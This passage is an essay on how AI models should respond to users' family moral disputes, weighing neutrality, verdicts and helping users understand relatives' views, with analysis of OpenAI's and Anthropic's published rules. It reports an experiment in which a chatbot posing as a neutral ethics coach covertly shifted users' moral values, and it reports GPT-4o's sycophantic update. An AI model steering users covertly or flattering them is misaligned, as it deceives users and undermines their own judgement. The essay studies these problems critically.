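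In his speech *How Therapy Can Be Hazardous To Your Marital Health*, Doherty says this kind of cost-benefit analysis "disguises itself as neutral". He cites a survey of American marriage and family therapists in which nearly two-thirds called themselves neutral on marriage and divorce, and he argues that such neutrality often favors the more self-oriented spouse. The spouse who wants to leave tends to talk about needs and happiness, and therapists ask about the same things, while a promise made years ago has no obvious place in the conversation. In *Why We Shouldn't Be Neutral about Divorce*, he complains that therapists have "a hundred ways" to ask clients what is best for themselves, but few to raise the interests of the other people involved.

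A neutral reply to Lena could easily have the same fault. If the assistant asks, "What would you gain from the move, and what would you lose?", her mother's fear of institutions and Marco's reliance on the promise count only as far as they bother Lena, even though the question sounds even-handed.

Doherty and his colleague Steven Harris have tried to measure how often therapists undermine relationships. Their first survey, from 2022, asked people who had been in individual therapy whether the therapist had suggested, for example, that their partner would never change or had a personality disorder. Such remarks were common. The follow-up, *Relationship Undermining in Couple Therapy* (Doherty, Harris and Mussa, 2024), surveyed 270 people who were or had been in couple therapy with a mental health professional. They were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small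 paid tasks, and reported whether their therapist had done any of six things.

| What the therapist did, as the client remembered it | Share of clients |
|---|---|
| Proposed individual therapy instead of couple therapy | 28% |
| Told one partner that the other had a personality problem | 14% |
| Told the couple they were incompatible | 11% |
| Said he or she could not help them | 10% |
| Suggested the marriage was probably beyond repair | 10% |
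| Said divorce was the best or most realistic option | 10% |

Forty per cent of the clients reported at least one of these. The more kinds they reported, the less helpful they had found the therapy (a correlation of −0.25) and the worse their relationship was afterwards (−0.23), though both correlations are fairly weak. About a quarter of the clients had since separated or divorced. One kind of statement was associated with 38% higher odds of this, according to the researchers, though their regression coefficient works out at about 46%.

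The clients relied on memory, and couples in deeper trouble may simply have heard more pessimistic remarks, as the researchers acknowledge. The most common item, suggesting individual therapy, may sometimes have been good advice.

A bigger problem with using the survey against neutrality is that it mostly counts therapists who weren't neutral, since a therapist who says that divorce is the best option has given a verdict. A defender of neutrality could cite it too. The evidence that neutral therapists favour self-interest is mainly Doherty's own cases and stories from clients, relatives and friends about what their therapists said. He concedes that he wasn't present at the sessions they described, so he too was relying on one-sided accounts.

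Doherty's remedy is for therapists to state their values openly. He tells couples that he leans towards saving the marriage if possible, and that the decision is theirs. This seems compatible with the counselling code, since telling a client about a value is different from imposing it. The review *Couple therapy in the 2020s*, however, describes divorce as a potentially positive path for couples, and treats a balanced position between staying together and parting as essential to the work.

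A defender of neutrality can accept most of the criticism. Doherty withheld a verdict in Mary Ann's case but didn't give her husband and children a fair hearing. An assistant could avoid his mistake by asking Lena what would be right for her mother and Marco as well as for herself, without telling her what she should do. Doherty would probably answer that nobody gets the balance exactly right and that it is better to admit a leaning. An assistant can also do that if it knows of one.

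### False balance, abandonment and power at home

Neutrality can lead to false balance, presenting two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. If Tom's parents insist that no child can grow properly without meat, an assistant that tells him "some people think so, others disagree" has misinformed him.

Defenders reply that neutrality applies only to contested moral questions. The assistant should answer factual questions directly, and it can call a bad moral argument bad. Suppose Daniel's parents say he owes them the baptism because they paid for his upbringing. The assistant can tell him that hardly any philosophers defend the view that children owe their parents a simple debt, without telling him whether to refuse.

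This is a good reply, but somebody still has to decide which questions are contested, and that decision isn't neutral. Daniel's parents may believe it is a fact that baptism matters for their grandson's soul. In their eyes, an assistant that treats this as one view among several has already sided with Daniel. A defender of neutrality can at best answer that deciding which questions are contested takes far fewer moral judgements than ruling on every family's quarrel.

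Another objection is that staying neutral abandons people who need help. Lena has been up half the night with her mother, and a balanced list of considerations may leave her feeling alone with the problem. The counselling code that forbids counsellors to impose their values also forbids them to abandon or neglect clients. *How Does Therapy Harm?* brings together clients' accounts of harmful therapy, in which some therapists pushed their own agenda and others seemed "too passive, vague and silent".

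But an assistant can help Lena without giving a verdict. It can work out with her what a night carer would cost, what to ask when she visits the home, and how to raise the subject with Marco. It can also ask which decision she would find harder to explain to her mother. This answers the objection for most users, but not for those who have done all of that and still want to know what somebody else thinks. A neutral assistant can only tell them openly that it won't give an opinion, and suggest that they ask someone who knows the family.

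The objection about power is harder to answer. While people deliberate, things usually stay as they are, which suits some family members better than others. Until Lena decides, her mother stays at home, so Marco gets what he wants and Lena does most of the work. Tom's daughter keeps eating sausages on Saturdays while he deliberates. But delay suits Daniel, because his son stays unbaptised until he agrees. In Doherty's examples, neutrality helps the spouse who wants to leave. The advantage seems to go to whoever can get their way without the other person's consent, whether or not they are more powerful in other respects.

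Defenders of neutrality can reply that an assistant is free to point out when one person is doing more of the work while a disagreement continues. It could say, "While you and Marco are deciding, you're doing nearly every night. Could he take some of them?" without judging who is right about the promise.

Money makes this harder. Suppose Daniel's parents pay half his rent. They have never linked the rent to the baptism, but he thinks about it. If the assistant gives him a neutral list that includes "staying on good terms with your parents" as a reason to agree, the rent can influence his decision without being mentioned. The assistant could ask Daniel what he would do if he paid all the rent himself. If his parents threaten to stop paying unless the boy is baptised, the dispute has moved towards coercion, and at some point the assistant has to stop being neutral.

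## The case for helping the user understand the other person's moral view

On the third view, the assistant's main job is to help Tom see what his parents think is at stake, and then to help with whatever he wants to do about it. A verdict on the Saturday sausages, or a fair list of considerations, could leave him with no idea why they care so much.

### What moral empathy is

Ditto and Koleva (2011), in *Moral Empathy Gaps and the American Culture War*, argue that we find it hard to understand how other people think because we can't feel what they feel. They call this a moral empathy gap when it concerns moral convictions. Tom sees a dead pig when he looks at a sausage. His mother never has, so his refusal to eat it looks like a fad to her. Tom, in turn, doesn't feel that refusing a mother's cooking means rejecting her. According to Ditto and Koleva, these gaps make conflicts worse because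 people conclude that anyone who disagrees with them is stupid or malicious.

Moral empathy closes the gap in understanding between Tom and his mother. A fair test of his moral empathy is whether he could state her view in words she would accept as her own.

Tom can pass that test without agreeing with her, and he can still object to what she does. Moral empathy is also different from feeling sorry for her. If he decides that she only cooks meat because she is lonely, he may be kinder to her, but he has explained her view away instead of understanding it.

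The research behind the idea is mostly about American politics. According to a popular theory, the left bases its moral judgments on care and fairness, while the right also considers loyalty, authority and sanctity. Johnston, Ciuk and Lopez (2025), in *Estimating moral disagreement in American politics*, point out that the evidence for this divide rests largely on one questionnaire with serious limitations. Tom's problem doesn't depend on the theory, though, since he and his mother could vote the same way and still be baffled by each other. Thull (2024) argues that politics and personal relationships need different norms for handling emotion about moral disagreement, and objects to applying the norms of intimate life to politics. Someone who agreed could still want empathy within a family.

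### Why an assistant should help with this

Tom can correct the assistant when it gets him wrong, but his mother isn't there to do the same. A friend who knew them both might say, "That doesn't sound like her," but the assistant knows her only through Tom. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* raises the worry that chatbots turn two-way exchanges into private ones, where other people have fewer chances to give their own perspective. If the assistant doesn't speak up for his mother, nobody in the conversation will. Therapists who see one member of a family face the same problem, and *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) lists a willingness to "complicate one-sided accounts" among the things therapy depends on.

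Tom also has to go on dealing with his parents. Even if he is right about animals, he isn't in their kitchen on Saturdays, so he needs their cooperation, and being told he is right won't get it. If he knew what they minded most, he might find something to offer them.

Users may also mistake a difference of values for a defect in the other person. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* suggests that, at least in politics, people usually make this mistake about intelligence more than character. If Tom thinks his parents are stupid, he will send them more articles about pigs, and if he thinks they are spiteful, he may stop the visits to punish them. Neither will help if they understood him the first time but disagree.

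Trials are needed to find out whether seeing the other side mends relationships. But Tom has a reason to understand his parents accurately even if they never get on better, because he has to decide whether to leave his daughter with them.

### The method in six steps

1. The assistant acknowledges the user's feelings, preferably in the user's own words. Strong emotions often overwhelm people's ability to see from someone else's perspective, as *When emotions block understanding* observes, so an explanation of the mother's view will probably be wasted on Tom while he is still furious.

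2. It asks what the other person has actually said. Users tend to report conclusions, such as "they don't respect me". The parents' own words rule out some explanations and suggest others.

3. It offers two or three sincere moral reasons that the other person may have, and marks them as guesses. "She likes being in control" isn't a moral reason. The assistant should also look beyond the first reasons that occur to it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that in dilemmas where people strongly disagree, models rely on a narrower set of values than people do, and that prompting them to consider more values substantially reduced the difference.

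4. It separates the values that the two sides share from those that conflict. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* found that American partisans exaggerate how different the other side's values are, largely because they underestimate how much the other side shares their own. Families may well do this too. The assistant shouldn't play down a real conflict, however, or Tom will walk into his parents' kitchen expecting an agreement that isn't there.

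5. It suggests a question for the user to put to the other person. Up to this point, Tom has only been perspective-taking, meaning that he has imagined how things look to his mother. Asking her is perspective-getting, and according to the title of a 2018 paper by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, which *ASIDE* cites, accurate understanding requires it.

6. It returns to what the user wants to do. Tom came for help with a problem, and without this step he gets a lesson about his mother instead.

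The assistant doesn't have to go through all of this every time. If Daniel only wants someone to listen, it should stop after the first step.

### Tom's Saturdays

Suppose Tom writes on Saturday evening: "They gave her sausages again, right in front of me. It was like a slap in the face. They have no respect for what I believe. How do I make them stop?"

"That was a slap in the face, and your daughter was watching," the assistant replies. "I'd like to help you change this. What do they say when you bring it up?"

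Tom says his father always answers "our house, our rules". His mother says that a growing girl has to eat properly, and that Tom ate the same food and turned out fine.

"I don't know your parents, so these are guesses," the assistant writes. "When your mother says you turned out fine, she may be hearing your rule as criticism of how she raised you. Or she may think a grandmother has a duty to feed a child well, and that a meal without meat falls short. Your father may believe that guests should accept what the host serves. Does any of that sound like them?"

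The first one does, Tom says. His mother went very quiet when he told her that sausages were dead animals.

"It sounds like you all want your daughter to be healthy and to enjoy her Saturdays," the assistant answers. "You disagree about whether it's wrong to kill animals for food, and about who decides what she eats at their house. Understanding your mother won't settle either question. But you could ask her, 'When I say I don't want her to eat meat, what does that sound like to you?' If she's worried about nutrition, a dietitian can help. You asked how to make them stop. Do you want to work on that now, or talk to your mother first?"

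Tom says that he still wants them to stop, and asks for help with the wording.

He hasn't changed his mind about meat, but that doesn't mean the assistant failed. He now has a likely explanation of why his last attempt went badly. It came from his mother's remark about turning out fine, which he hadn't thought worth mentioning until the assistant asked. The assistant also acknowledged the slap in the face without agreeing that his parents have no respect for him, which it couldn't know.

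### Putting a request in the listener's terms

Tom's own reason for the request, that killing animals is wrong, has already failed with his mother. Moral reframing means putting a request in terms of the listener's values instead of one's own. The Notre Dame Deloitte Center for Ethical Leadership's *To influence others, bridge the moral empathy gap*, a piece of advice for managers and other leaders, recommends starting from the moral concerns that motivate the other person. Tom might write:

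> Mum, I know how much love went into those Saturday lunches when I was small, and I want her to have that from you too. You brought me up to stick to what I think is right, and for me that means no meat for her. Could you teach her to make your potato pancakes instead?

He is asking for the same thing as before, but now he appeals to family tradition and to his mother's pride in how she raised him.

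The assistant has to be careful what it adds to a message like this. "I'm not saying you did anything wrong" would probably soothe her, but Tom thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food, so he may not be able to say it honestly. "I know you did it out of love" may be both true and kind. The assistant can ask him which he means.

One way to tell reframing from manipulation is to imagine Tom's mother reading the whole chat. She might be touched, or a little amused, to see him looking for words that would persuade her. If she found he had made up a paediatrician's warning, she would rightly feel deceived. A message can also be manipulative without containing a lie. "If you loved her, you'd stop" makes the meal a test of love, so his mother can't refuse without seeming to fail it.

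It is harder to say what Daniel may do. Suppose his parents' church teaches that nobody should make a vow insincerely. He could point out that, by their own standards, he shouldn't make baptismal vows he doesn't believe. He rejects the authority of that teaching, but arguing from it is honest as long as he doesn't pretend to accept it. If he started quoting scripture as though he had come back to the faith, he would be manipulating them.

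### Taking each person's side in turn

Helping a user understand the other person's moral view has a precedent in family therapy. The psychiatrist Ivan Boszormenyi-Nagy founded contextual therapy, which holds that relationships between relatives depend mainly on how fairly they treat each other. In its central technique, multidirected partiality, the therapist takes the side of each family member in turn, including those who aren't in the room, and expects each of them to consider the others.

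Ducommun-Nagy (2026) writes in *Mental illness* that each person should have the same chance to present their side in their own terms and say how fair they find the relationship. The hope is that people will be more willing to listen to the others once they have had the therapist's full attention. The first step of the six-step method relies on the same hope.

One of her cases closely resembles an assistant's position. A 15-year-old girl was in hospital with severe depression. Her mother, who had a delusional disorder, had disconnected the family's telephone because she believed people were ringing to taunt her, so the girl could no longer reach her friends. When the mother asked to see the therapist alone, the therapist told her that being taunted was an injustice, whether or not the callers existed, and that it was also unfair to know what her daughter needed and be unable to help. Then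 the therapist asked about voicemail. The mother liked the idea because she thought her tormentors wouldn't risk leaving messages, while her daughters' friends could.

The therapist saw the mother alone and took her side, yet still got something for the daughter. But the therapist had already met the whole family, while an assistant usually hasn't met anyone involved.

In the other case, a teenager with severe difficulties in maths kept attacking his younger brother, who was very good at it. The therapist acknowledged in front of the family how unfair this must seem. The brother said he understood that things were easier for him, but that he shouldn't be attacked for it. He understood without excusing, which is what the assistant is trying to help Tom do. According to Ducommun-Nagy, the attacks were no longer a problem on later visits, or at least the boy's behaviour had clearly improved.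 She offers both cases as illustrations from her own practice, and hopes that researchers will test whether the therapy works.

Boszormenyi-Nagy meant multidirected partiality as an alternative to neutrality, but some therapists treat the two as the same. *Integrative systemic and family therapy for social anxiety disorder*, a treatment manual, equates them and recommends giving family members similar amounts of speaking time. While a neutral reply tells Daniel that his parents "may feel" baptism matters, a reply based on multidirected partiality presents their case, and then his, as each side would put it. For the parents, the assistant could write, "If you believed that your grandson's soul was at risk, you would ask more than once too."

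### When to validate and when to challenge

Validating someone means acknowledging that their feelings make sense. Therapists disagree about how long to validate a person before questioning what the person thinks. For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 clinicians and trainees about conversations in which a client had become frustrated with a mental health chatbot or withdrawn from it. The clinicians described how they would respond and then rated replies by ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.

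Validation was the clinicians' most common response, and several described it as a first step, followed by open questions, some explanation, and working out with the client what to do next. The models were often good at validation but then tended to rush to solutions or remain superficial, and their replies averaged 2.99 out of 5. Several clinicians also complained that the models assumed what the client felt instead of asking, and one said that such validation "might be really off".

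The clinicians were divided about agreeing with clients. One thought agreement helped in the situation she was shown. Another said agreement "doesn't challenge thinking", and a third said growth may require conflict and disagreement. A fourth would introduce a challenge later in the conversation. None of the conversations was about helping a client see a relative's moral view, so the study supports the order of the steps more than the method as a whole.

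*Move by Move* (2026), which is about steering how models conduct psychotherapy, gives more definite criteria for challenging a belief. A challenge is appropriate when the belief seems to be keeping the problem going, but not when there is too little trust, when the person first needs safety or basic support, or when it would come across as pushing the clinician's own view. Tom's belief that his parents have no respect for him may well be keeping the quarrel going, so the assistant has reason to question it, but not in its first sentence.

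### Whether it feels like betrayal

A user who has just been hurt may hear "your mother may have felt criticised" as "your mother was right". For *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), researchers asked LGBTQ+ people about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Some complained that the chatbots were "too pro-me". Others valued the validation, often because they had no comparable support from people. A man whose parents refuse to meet his boyfriend, for example, may have relatives who have been telling him for years to see his parents' side. If an assistant starts explaining his parents' reasons, it will sound to him like those relatives.

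Acknowledging the user's feelings first won't always be enough. The assistant can ask, "Would it help to think about where they're coming from, or not today?" and accept the answer. It should also stop trying to explain the other person's view when someone may be in danger, since *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) found models recommending "communication" in cases where Reddit users advised leaving.

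Other users feel disloyal when the assistant takes their side against a relative. Clinicians interviewed for *Cultural suitability of schema therapy* said that some clients who put family first felt guilty about standing up to a critical parental voice in their own heads. One clinician described this as feeling "like you're betraying your family". A daughter who feels this way may find it easier to say what her father did wrong once the assistant has considered his view fairly.

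### Guessing at another person's mind

The assistant has never met Tom's mother, and there is good evidence that models are poor at this kind of guess. In *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) simulated social situations in which one character had a hidden motive, such as undermining a colleague while appearing helpful. A simulated user then described the events to a model, which had to identify the motive. Groups of ten people, deciding by majority vote, got it right 88% of the time from the user's first message, while none of the 12 models exceeded 81%. Nudging the simulated user towards the wrong interpretation made the models more likely to adopt it too. Longer conversations didn't reliably help, because they gave a model more chances to adopt the user's framing as well as to ask questions.

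These cases were easy because each had two possible motives and the behaviour was designed to point clearly to one of them. Tom's mother, however, could be worried about protein, hurt by his criticism and fond of cooking sausages all at once.

Calling an interpretation a guess doesn't solve the problem either. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of ambiguous behaviour, such as a supervisor turning cold for no stated reason, to three models from early 2025. Only 9 of the 72 replies left the matter open. Most used words like "maybe" but still built the whole answer around one interpretation. The standard was strict, since advice that presupposed an interpretation also counted against a reply. Models differ a good deal in how readily they infer what people believe or feel. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Llama 3.3 70B did so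 in about 68% of its replies, and GPT-4.1 Mini in about 18%.

The best answer to this objection is that the assistant doesn't need to read the mother's mind, because it knows a lot about why people in general hold moral views. It can tell Tom that some grandparents hear a rule like this as a criticism of how they raised their own children, which is true whatever his mother thinks. Tom can judge whether that sounds like her and then ask her whether it's right. The method becomes much riskier if he never asks, because he would then have replaced an unkind theory about his mother with a kind one that might be just as wrong.

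### Empathy as a moral agenda

Tom asked how to make his parents stop, and nobody asked him whether he wanted to understand them. An assistant that suggests he try assumes that the relationship is worth some effort and that he should be the one to make that effort. The second assumption is more troubling. Lena already does most of the caring for her mother, and asking her to understand Marco as well gives her more to do simply because she was the one who opened the chat. The assistant can at least suggest that she ask Marco what he thinks her nights are like.

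Empathy is also a disputed value. *The outbreak of war on empathy*, in Christian Scholar's Review, describes and condemns attacks on it in American religion and politics. Some psychologists and philosophers consider it a poor or even dangerous guide to right and wrong, while Zaki's *Empathy Is a Moral Force* defends it as a "noisy but useful moral compass". Moral empathy avoids part of this dispute because Tom is using it to find out what his parents believe, not to decide what is right, and he can still reject their beliefs.

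Some family therapists, like Doherty, admit to having an agenda. According to *Affordances and Opportunities for Relational Wellness*, a therapist who works with whole families is "neither passive nor neutral" and always leans towards what is good for the relationship. An assistant can be equally open about its own leaning, for example by telling Tom, "I think it would help to know why this matters to them, but we can go straight to the message if you prefer."

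The alternative is to steer Tom without telling him. In the experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position", but its real task was to shift people's ratings of how immoral something was, without revealing in which direction. Many of the questions it was meant to raise, such as who might be harmed and what alternatives people had overlooked, are good ones. An assistant that secretly aimed to reconcile families could ask Tom equally good questions, and he would have no way of knowing that it was steering him toward reconciliation. A developer that wants its assistant to encourage empathy should therefore say so in its published rules.

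## What developers' published rules say

A model specification is a developer's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's, called the Model Spec, covers conversations like Daniel's in some detail. It leans towards neutrality on moral questions, although some of its examples fit the other two views better. Its rules also conflict on how to respond when Daniel asks whether he is wrong, which is the question he is most likely to want answered.

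In the October version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives most rules a level of authority, which determines who can override them. Nobody can override a root-level rule during a conversation. Users and developers (here meaning businesses that build apps on OpenAI's models) can override a user-level rule, but only with an explicit instruction. A hint is enough to override a guideline. For example, asking the model to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

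| Rule | What it covers | Level | Can Daniel override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an objective point of view | Taking no stance on moral questions | User | Yes, explicitly |
| Don't have an agenda | Not steering the user | None shown, but worded as "must never" | Apparently not |
| Don't be sycophantic | Not flattering, or agreeing just to please | User | Yes, explicitly |
| Do not lie | Honesty, including no white lies | User | Yes, explicitly |
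| Respect real-world ties | Supporting the user's relationships and independence | Root | No |
| Uphold fairness | Using the same standards in similar cases | Root | No |
| Highlight possible misalignments | Mentioning conflicts with the user's long-term goals | Guideline | Yes, even with a hint |

OpenAI explained in its March 2026 essay that it requires explicit instructions to change the defaults of objectivity and truthfulness, so that users can see when they have changed. If Daniel complains about his parents for an hour, the assistant may become more casual, but it shouldn't gradually start taking his side.

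### Moral questions in general

Under OpenAI's objectivity rule, the assistant should generally answer a moral question with context, such as laws, social norms and the views of different cultures, "without taking a stance". OpenAI's example is whether euthanasia should be legal. The assistant should also present the strongest arguments for each position. So if Daniel asks whether parents should baptise babies at all, the assistant should give him a fair account of both sides, not just tell him "only you can decide".

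OpenAI wants the assistant to divide its attention between the two sides according to how widely people accept each view and how well the evidence supports it, rather than equally. This works for factual disputes, such as whether a vegetarian diet is safe for Tom's daughter. It is less helpful with baptism, because OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Nearly everyone at Daniel's parents' church may take infant baptism for granted, while hardly any of his friends do.

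There are two exceptions. The assistant should state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. It should also give a straight answer to questions with no moral ambiguity, such as OpenAI's example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Clear wrongs within families fall far from either example, since they are more serious than the sports question but less serious than genocide. The grandparent who feeds a child something the child is allergic to presumably falls under the second exception.

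Tom's objection to killing animals falls under neither, however strongly he feels about it. OpenAI concedes that its rule may leave the assistant neutral on things some people consider morally wrong, but argues that an AI assistant is meant to assist humanity, "not to shape it".

### Steering and flattery

Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant must never steer the user in pursuit of its own agenda. Examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, emphasising or leaving out certain viewpoints, and refusing to discuss controversial topics. Under a separate guideline, refusing counts as endorsing the status quo. In Daniel's case, the status quo is that the baby is unbaptised, so an assistant that refused to discuss religion would be helping him against his parents.

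The ban covers agendas, but it is less clear whether it covers unintended bias. A reply that states Daniel's reasons as facts but describes what his parents "may feel" emphasises Daniel's side. If that wording is only a habit from training, it serves no agenda in the ordinary sense, but it could influence Daniel as much as a deliberate slant would.

An assistant would plainly break the rule if it secretly tried to reconcile Daniel with his parents, but not if it explained why baptism matters to them when he asked. It is harder to judge whether the assistant may bring up their reasons unasked, though the guideline on misalignments gives it some room to do so. In OpenAI's example, a user who is saving for a home wants to resign the next day, and the assistant mentions the savings before drafting the letter. Similarly, if Daniel has said that he wants his son to grow up close to his grandparents,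 and now asks for a message cutting them off, the assistant should briefly point out the conflict and then respect his decision.

OpenAI's sycophancy rule supports a more outspoken assistant. When users ask for a critique of their ideas or work, the assistant should act as a "firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise. OpenAI says elsewhere that the assistant shouldn't be afraid to disagree respectfully or challenge the user's thinking. But the rule's examples are about a definition of the electoral college, a haiku about a McDonald's meal, and which American president is better, and none involves a user who may have treated somebody badly. Developers have to work out for themselves what a firm sounding board would tell Daniel about his last phone call with his mother.

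In a closer example, on honesty, a user who has cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive it. The assistant should reply that it can't predict this, and offer to talk about how people rebuild trust. "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" breaks the rule because it is a white lie told to reduce the user's anxiety. By the same reasoning, the assistant shouldn't promise Daniel that his parents will come round.

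By default, the honesty rule also protects third parties from being misled. But it is a user-level rule, so an explicit instruction can override it. If Tom explicitly asked for a message falsely claiming that a paediatrician had forbidden meat, the rule alone wouldn't stop the assistant from writing it. OpenAI does warn that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies.

None of these rules deals directly with one-sided accounts. The closest is the root-level fairness rule, under which the assistant should apply the same reasoning and standards to similar situations. In OpenAI's example, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem gets the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. If the rule extends to family quarrels, the assistant should judge the phone call by the same standard whether Daniel or his mother describes it. That would rule out moral sycophancy, which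 means siding with whichever party is the user.

### Friends and break-ups

The rule on real-world ties is mainly meant to keep people from becoming isolated or emotionally reliant on an AI, but two of its examples are relevant to family disagreements.

In one example, a user feels like giving up on all their friends because "they never understand me anyway". In the recommended reply, the AI sympathises, warns that cutting everyone off might be lonelier, points out that friends who don't understand straight away may still care, and asks whether the user has told them how they feel. This is a short version of the third view, because the AI interprets the friends' behaviour kindly and suggests talking to them. In the reply that breaks the rule, the AI agrees that people let you down and invites the user to rely on it instead.

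The other example is a user who is no longer sure they like their boyfriend and asks whether to break up with him. In the recommended reply, the assistant starts with "Only you can decide what's right for you" and then asks when things began to change. OpenAI rejects the reply "Honestly? Yes." because it answers the question for the user.

That rejected reply is a poor test of whether verdicts are ever acceptable, because it treats asking the question as proof that the relationship is over. A sensible, frank friend would reject it too. OpenAI gives no example of a careful verdict, with reasons and conditions, on a decision like this. But it generally instructs the assistant to help users build tools for handling life themselves, without making decisions for them, which suggests that the assistant should withhold even a careful verdict. The rule is at root level, so the user can't override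 it by insisting.

### "Am I wrong to refuse?"

OpenAI's rules support three different responses if Daniel asks whether he is wrong to refuse the baptism. The assistant could treat this as a moral question, like the one about euthanasia, and give him context without taking a stance. It could treat it as a personal decision, like the break-up, and help him decide without answering the question. Or it could treat his refusal as an idea he wants criticised, and tell him frankly where his reasoning is weak.

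OpenAI's other examples of private questions leave the matter open. In them, the assistant tells some users that they are doing nothing wrong, but never tells anyone that they are doing something wrong. A user who asks whether it's OK to celebrate Independence Day should hear "Absolutely!", and a lecture on the nation's history breaks the rules. Someone who enjoys reading erotica with his wife should hear that this is perfectly okay. When a user asks whether it's bad to take fentanyl twice a week, the recommended reply describes the dangers and possible treatment without moral judgement.

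This could make the answer depend on the wording. "Is it OK if we don't baptise him?" sounds like the Independence Day question, so Daniel might get simple reassurance. "Am I wrong to refuse?" sounds more like a request for judgement, and might get him a list of considerations. His mother could ask whether it's OK to want her grandson baptised and get reassurance too. Both would then go into Sunday's conversation believing the AI had backed them.

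Daniel could try to override the default by telling the assistant to skip the balance and say what it thinks. None of the users who do something like this in OpenAI's examples gets a frank opinion. One frustrated user doesn't want to hear both sides, and the assistant promises to frame things from the user's perspective from then on. That would give Daniel an ally, when he may have wanted an honest outsider. Another user demands that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and it pretends to flip a coin.

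OpenAI also accepts "I don't have any opinions on that" as a reply to the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?" This reply is misleading if the model would favour the same side no matter who asked or how often. Another accepted reply begins "I believe that it's a complex topic". Under a separate guideline, the assistant should present any opinion it gives as subjective, so OpenAI seems to expect that it will sometimes give one.

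A sensible way to reconcile the rules is to separate the public question from the private one. The assistant can stay neutral on whether parents should baptise babies, and leave the decision about this baby to his parents, but still answer frankly when Daniel asks how he behaved. If he told his mother that her faith was a fairy tale and asks whether that was wrong, the assistant can reply that it was unkind and that he could have refused the baptism without saying it. The assistant can say this without taking a position on infant baptism or making Daniel's decision for him. OpenAI's rules permit this reply but don't clearly require it.

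The answer also depends on the app, because OpenAI lets app developers replace the neutral default with their own viewpoint. A church could therefore offer an app that answers Daniel from the church's perspective, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know when a developer has done this. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where third-party customisation must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

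OpenAI has updated its Model Spec twice since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update added principles for users under 18. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists a commitment to encouraging offline relationships among them. The August 2026 update added more on teenagers and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This clarification may help with one-sided accounts, because a question like "Why doesn't my mother respect me?" assumes something the assistant can't check. The notes mention no change to the rules for adults on neutrality, flattery or personal decisions, although both updates also included smaller edits.

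### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement, so it is harder to predict from its constitution what Claude will tell Daniel.

The "professional reticence" that Rozenshtein describes is close to OpenAI's default on contested political and social questions. Infant baptism might count as such a question, but it is less clear that reticence should extend to how Daniel spoke to his mother. Rozenshtein also criticizes the constitution for giving a lot of weight to autonomy. Daniel's case rests largely on autonomy, so a model with those values might favor his side even when his mother is the one asking.

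Anthropic's study of personal guidance deals more directly with people who are absent from the conversation, through its example of a partner accused of gaslighting. The company also measures how often Claude is sycophantic in such conversations. The constitution requires Claude to be open about declining a task, so Claude could withhold a verdict from Daniel as long as it told him it was doing so.

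| What Daniel types | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Should babies be baptised? | Context and the best arguments, but no stance | Reticence, if this counts as a contested social question |
| Am I wrong to refuse? | Different rules support context, help with deciding, or frank criticism | Largely left to Claude's judgement |
| My mother is manipulating me, isn't she? | No direct rule on one-sided accounts, but the assistant shouldn't agree just to please him | Claude shouldn't confirm it after hearing only his side |
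| Just tell me what you think. | He can override neutrality, but the examples offer him an ally or a coin flip | Claude may decline, but must do so openly |

The two companies agree most about the public question and about flattery. Neither gives Daniel a clear rule for when he can expect a frank answer about his own behaviour. Their guidance also doesn't cover all six steps of the method for moral empathy, though OpenAI's example about giving up on friends comes closest.

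Few other developers had published anything comparable by 2025. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models from six developers but identified only three documents as behavioural specifications: OpenAI's, Anthropic's and a set of rules from Google for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. The paper tested models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba against the other companies' rules.

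Some of the published rules protect people outside the conversation. One rule on privacy includes the example of a user who suspects their spouse of cheating and wants to secretly monitor the spouse's phone. In the example's good answer, the assistant declines to help with the spying and suggests talking to the spouse, perhaps with a couples' therapist.

### How well models follow the rules

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. According to Ahmed and colleagues, OpenAI partly blamed an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Daniel would probably give a thumbs-up to a reply that took his side, and his mother wouldn't get to rate it.

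OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the document. It usually writes the rules for behaviour it expects to achieve within about three months, so training may lag behind. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can't cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new case.

OpenAI has built a test of how closely models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 specific points in the Spec. Each conversation comes with a note on what would count as following the rule. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

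| Model | Share of replies that followed the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models scored higher than GPT-4o, partly because the older models were tested on rules written after their training. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest in almost every main section of the document, at least 10 percentage points above GPT-4o.

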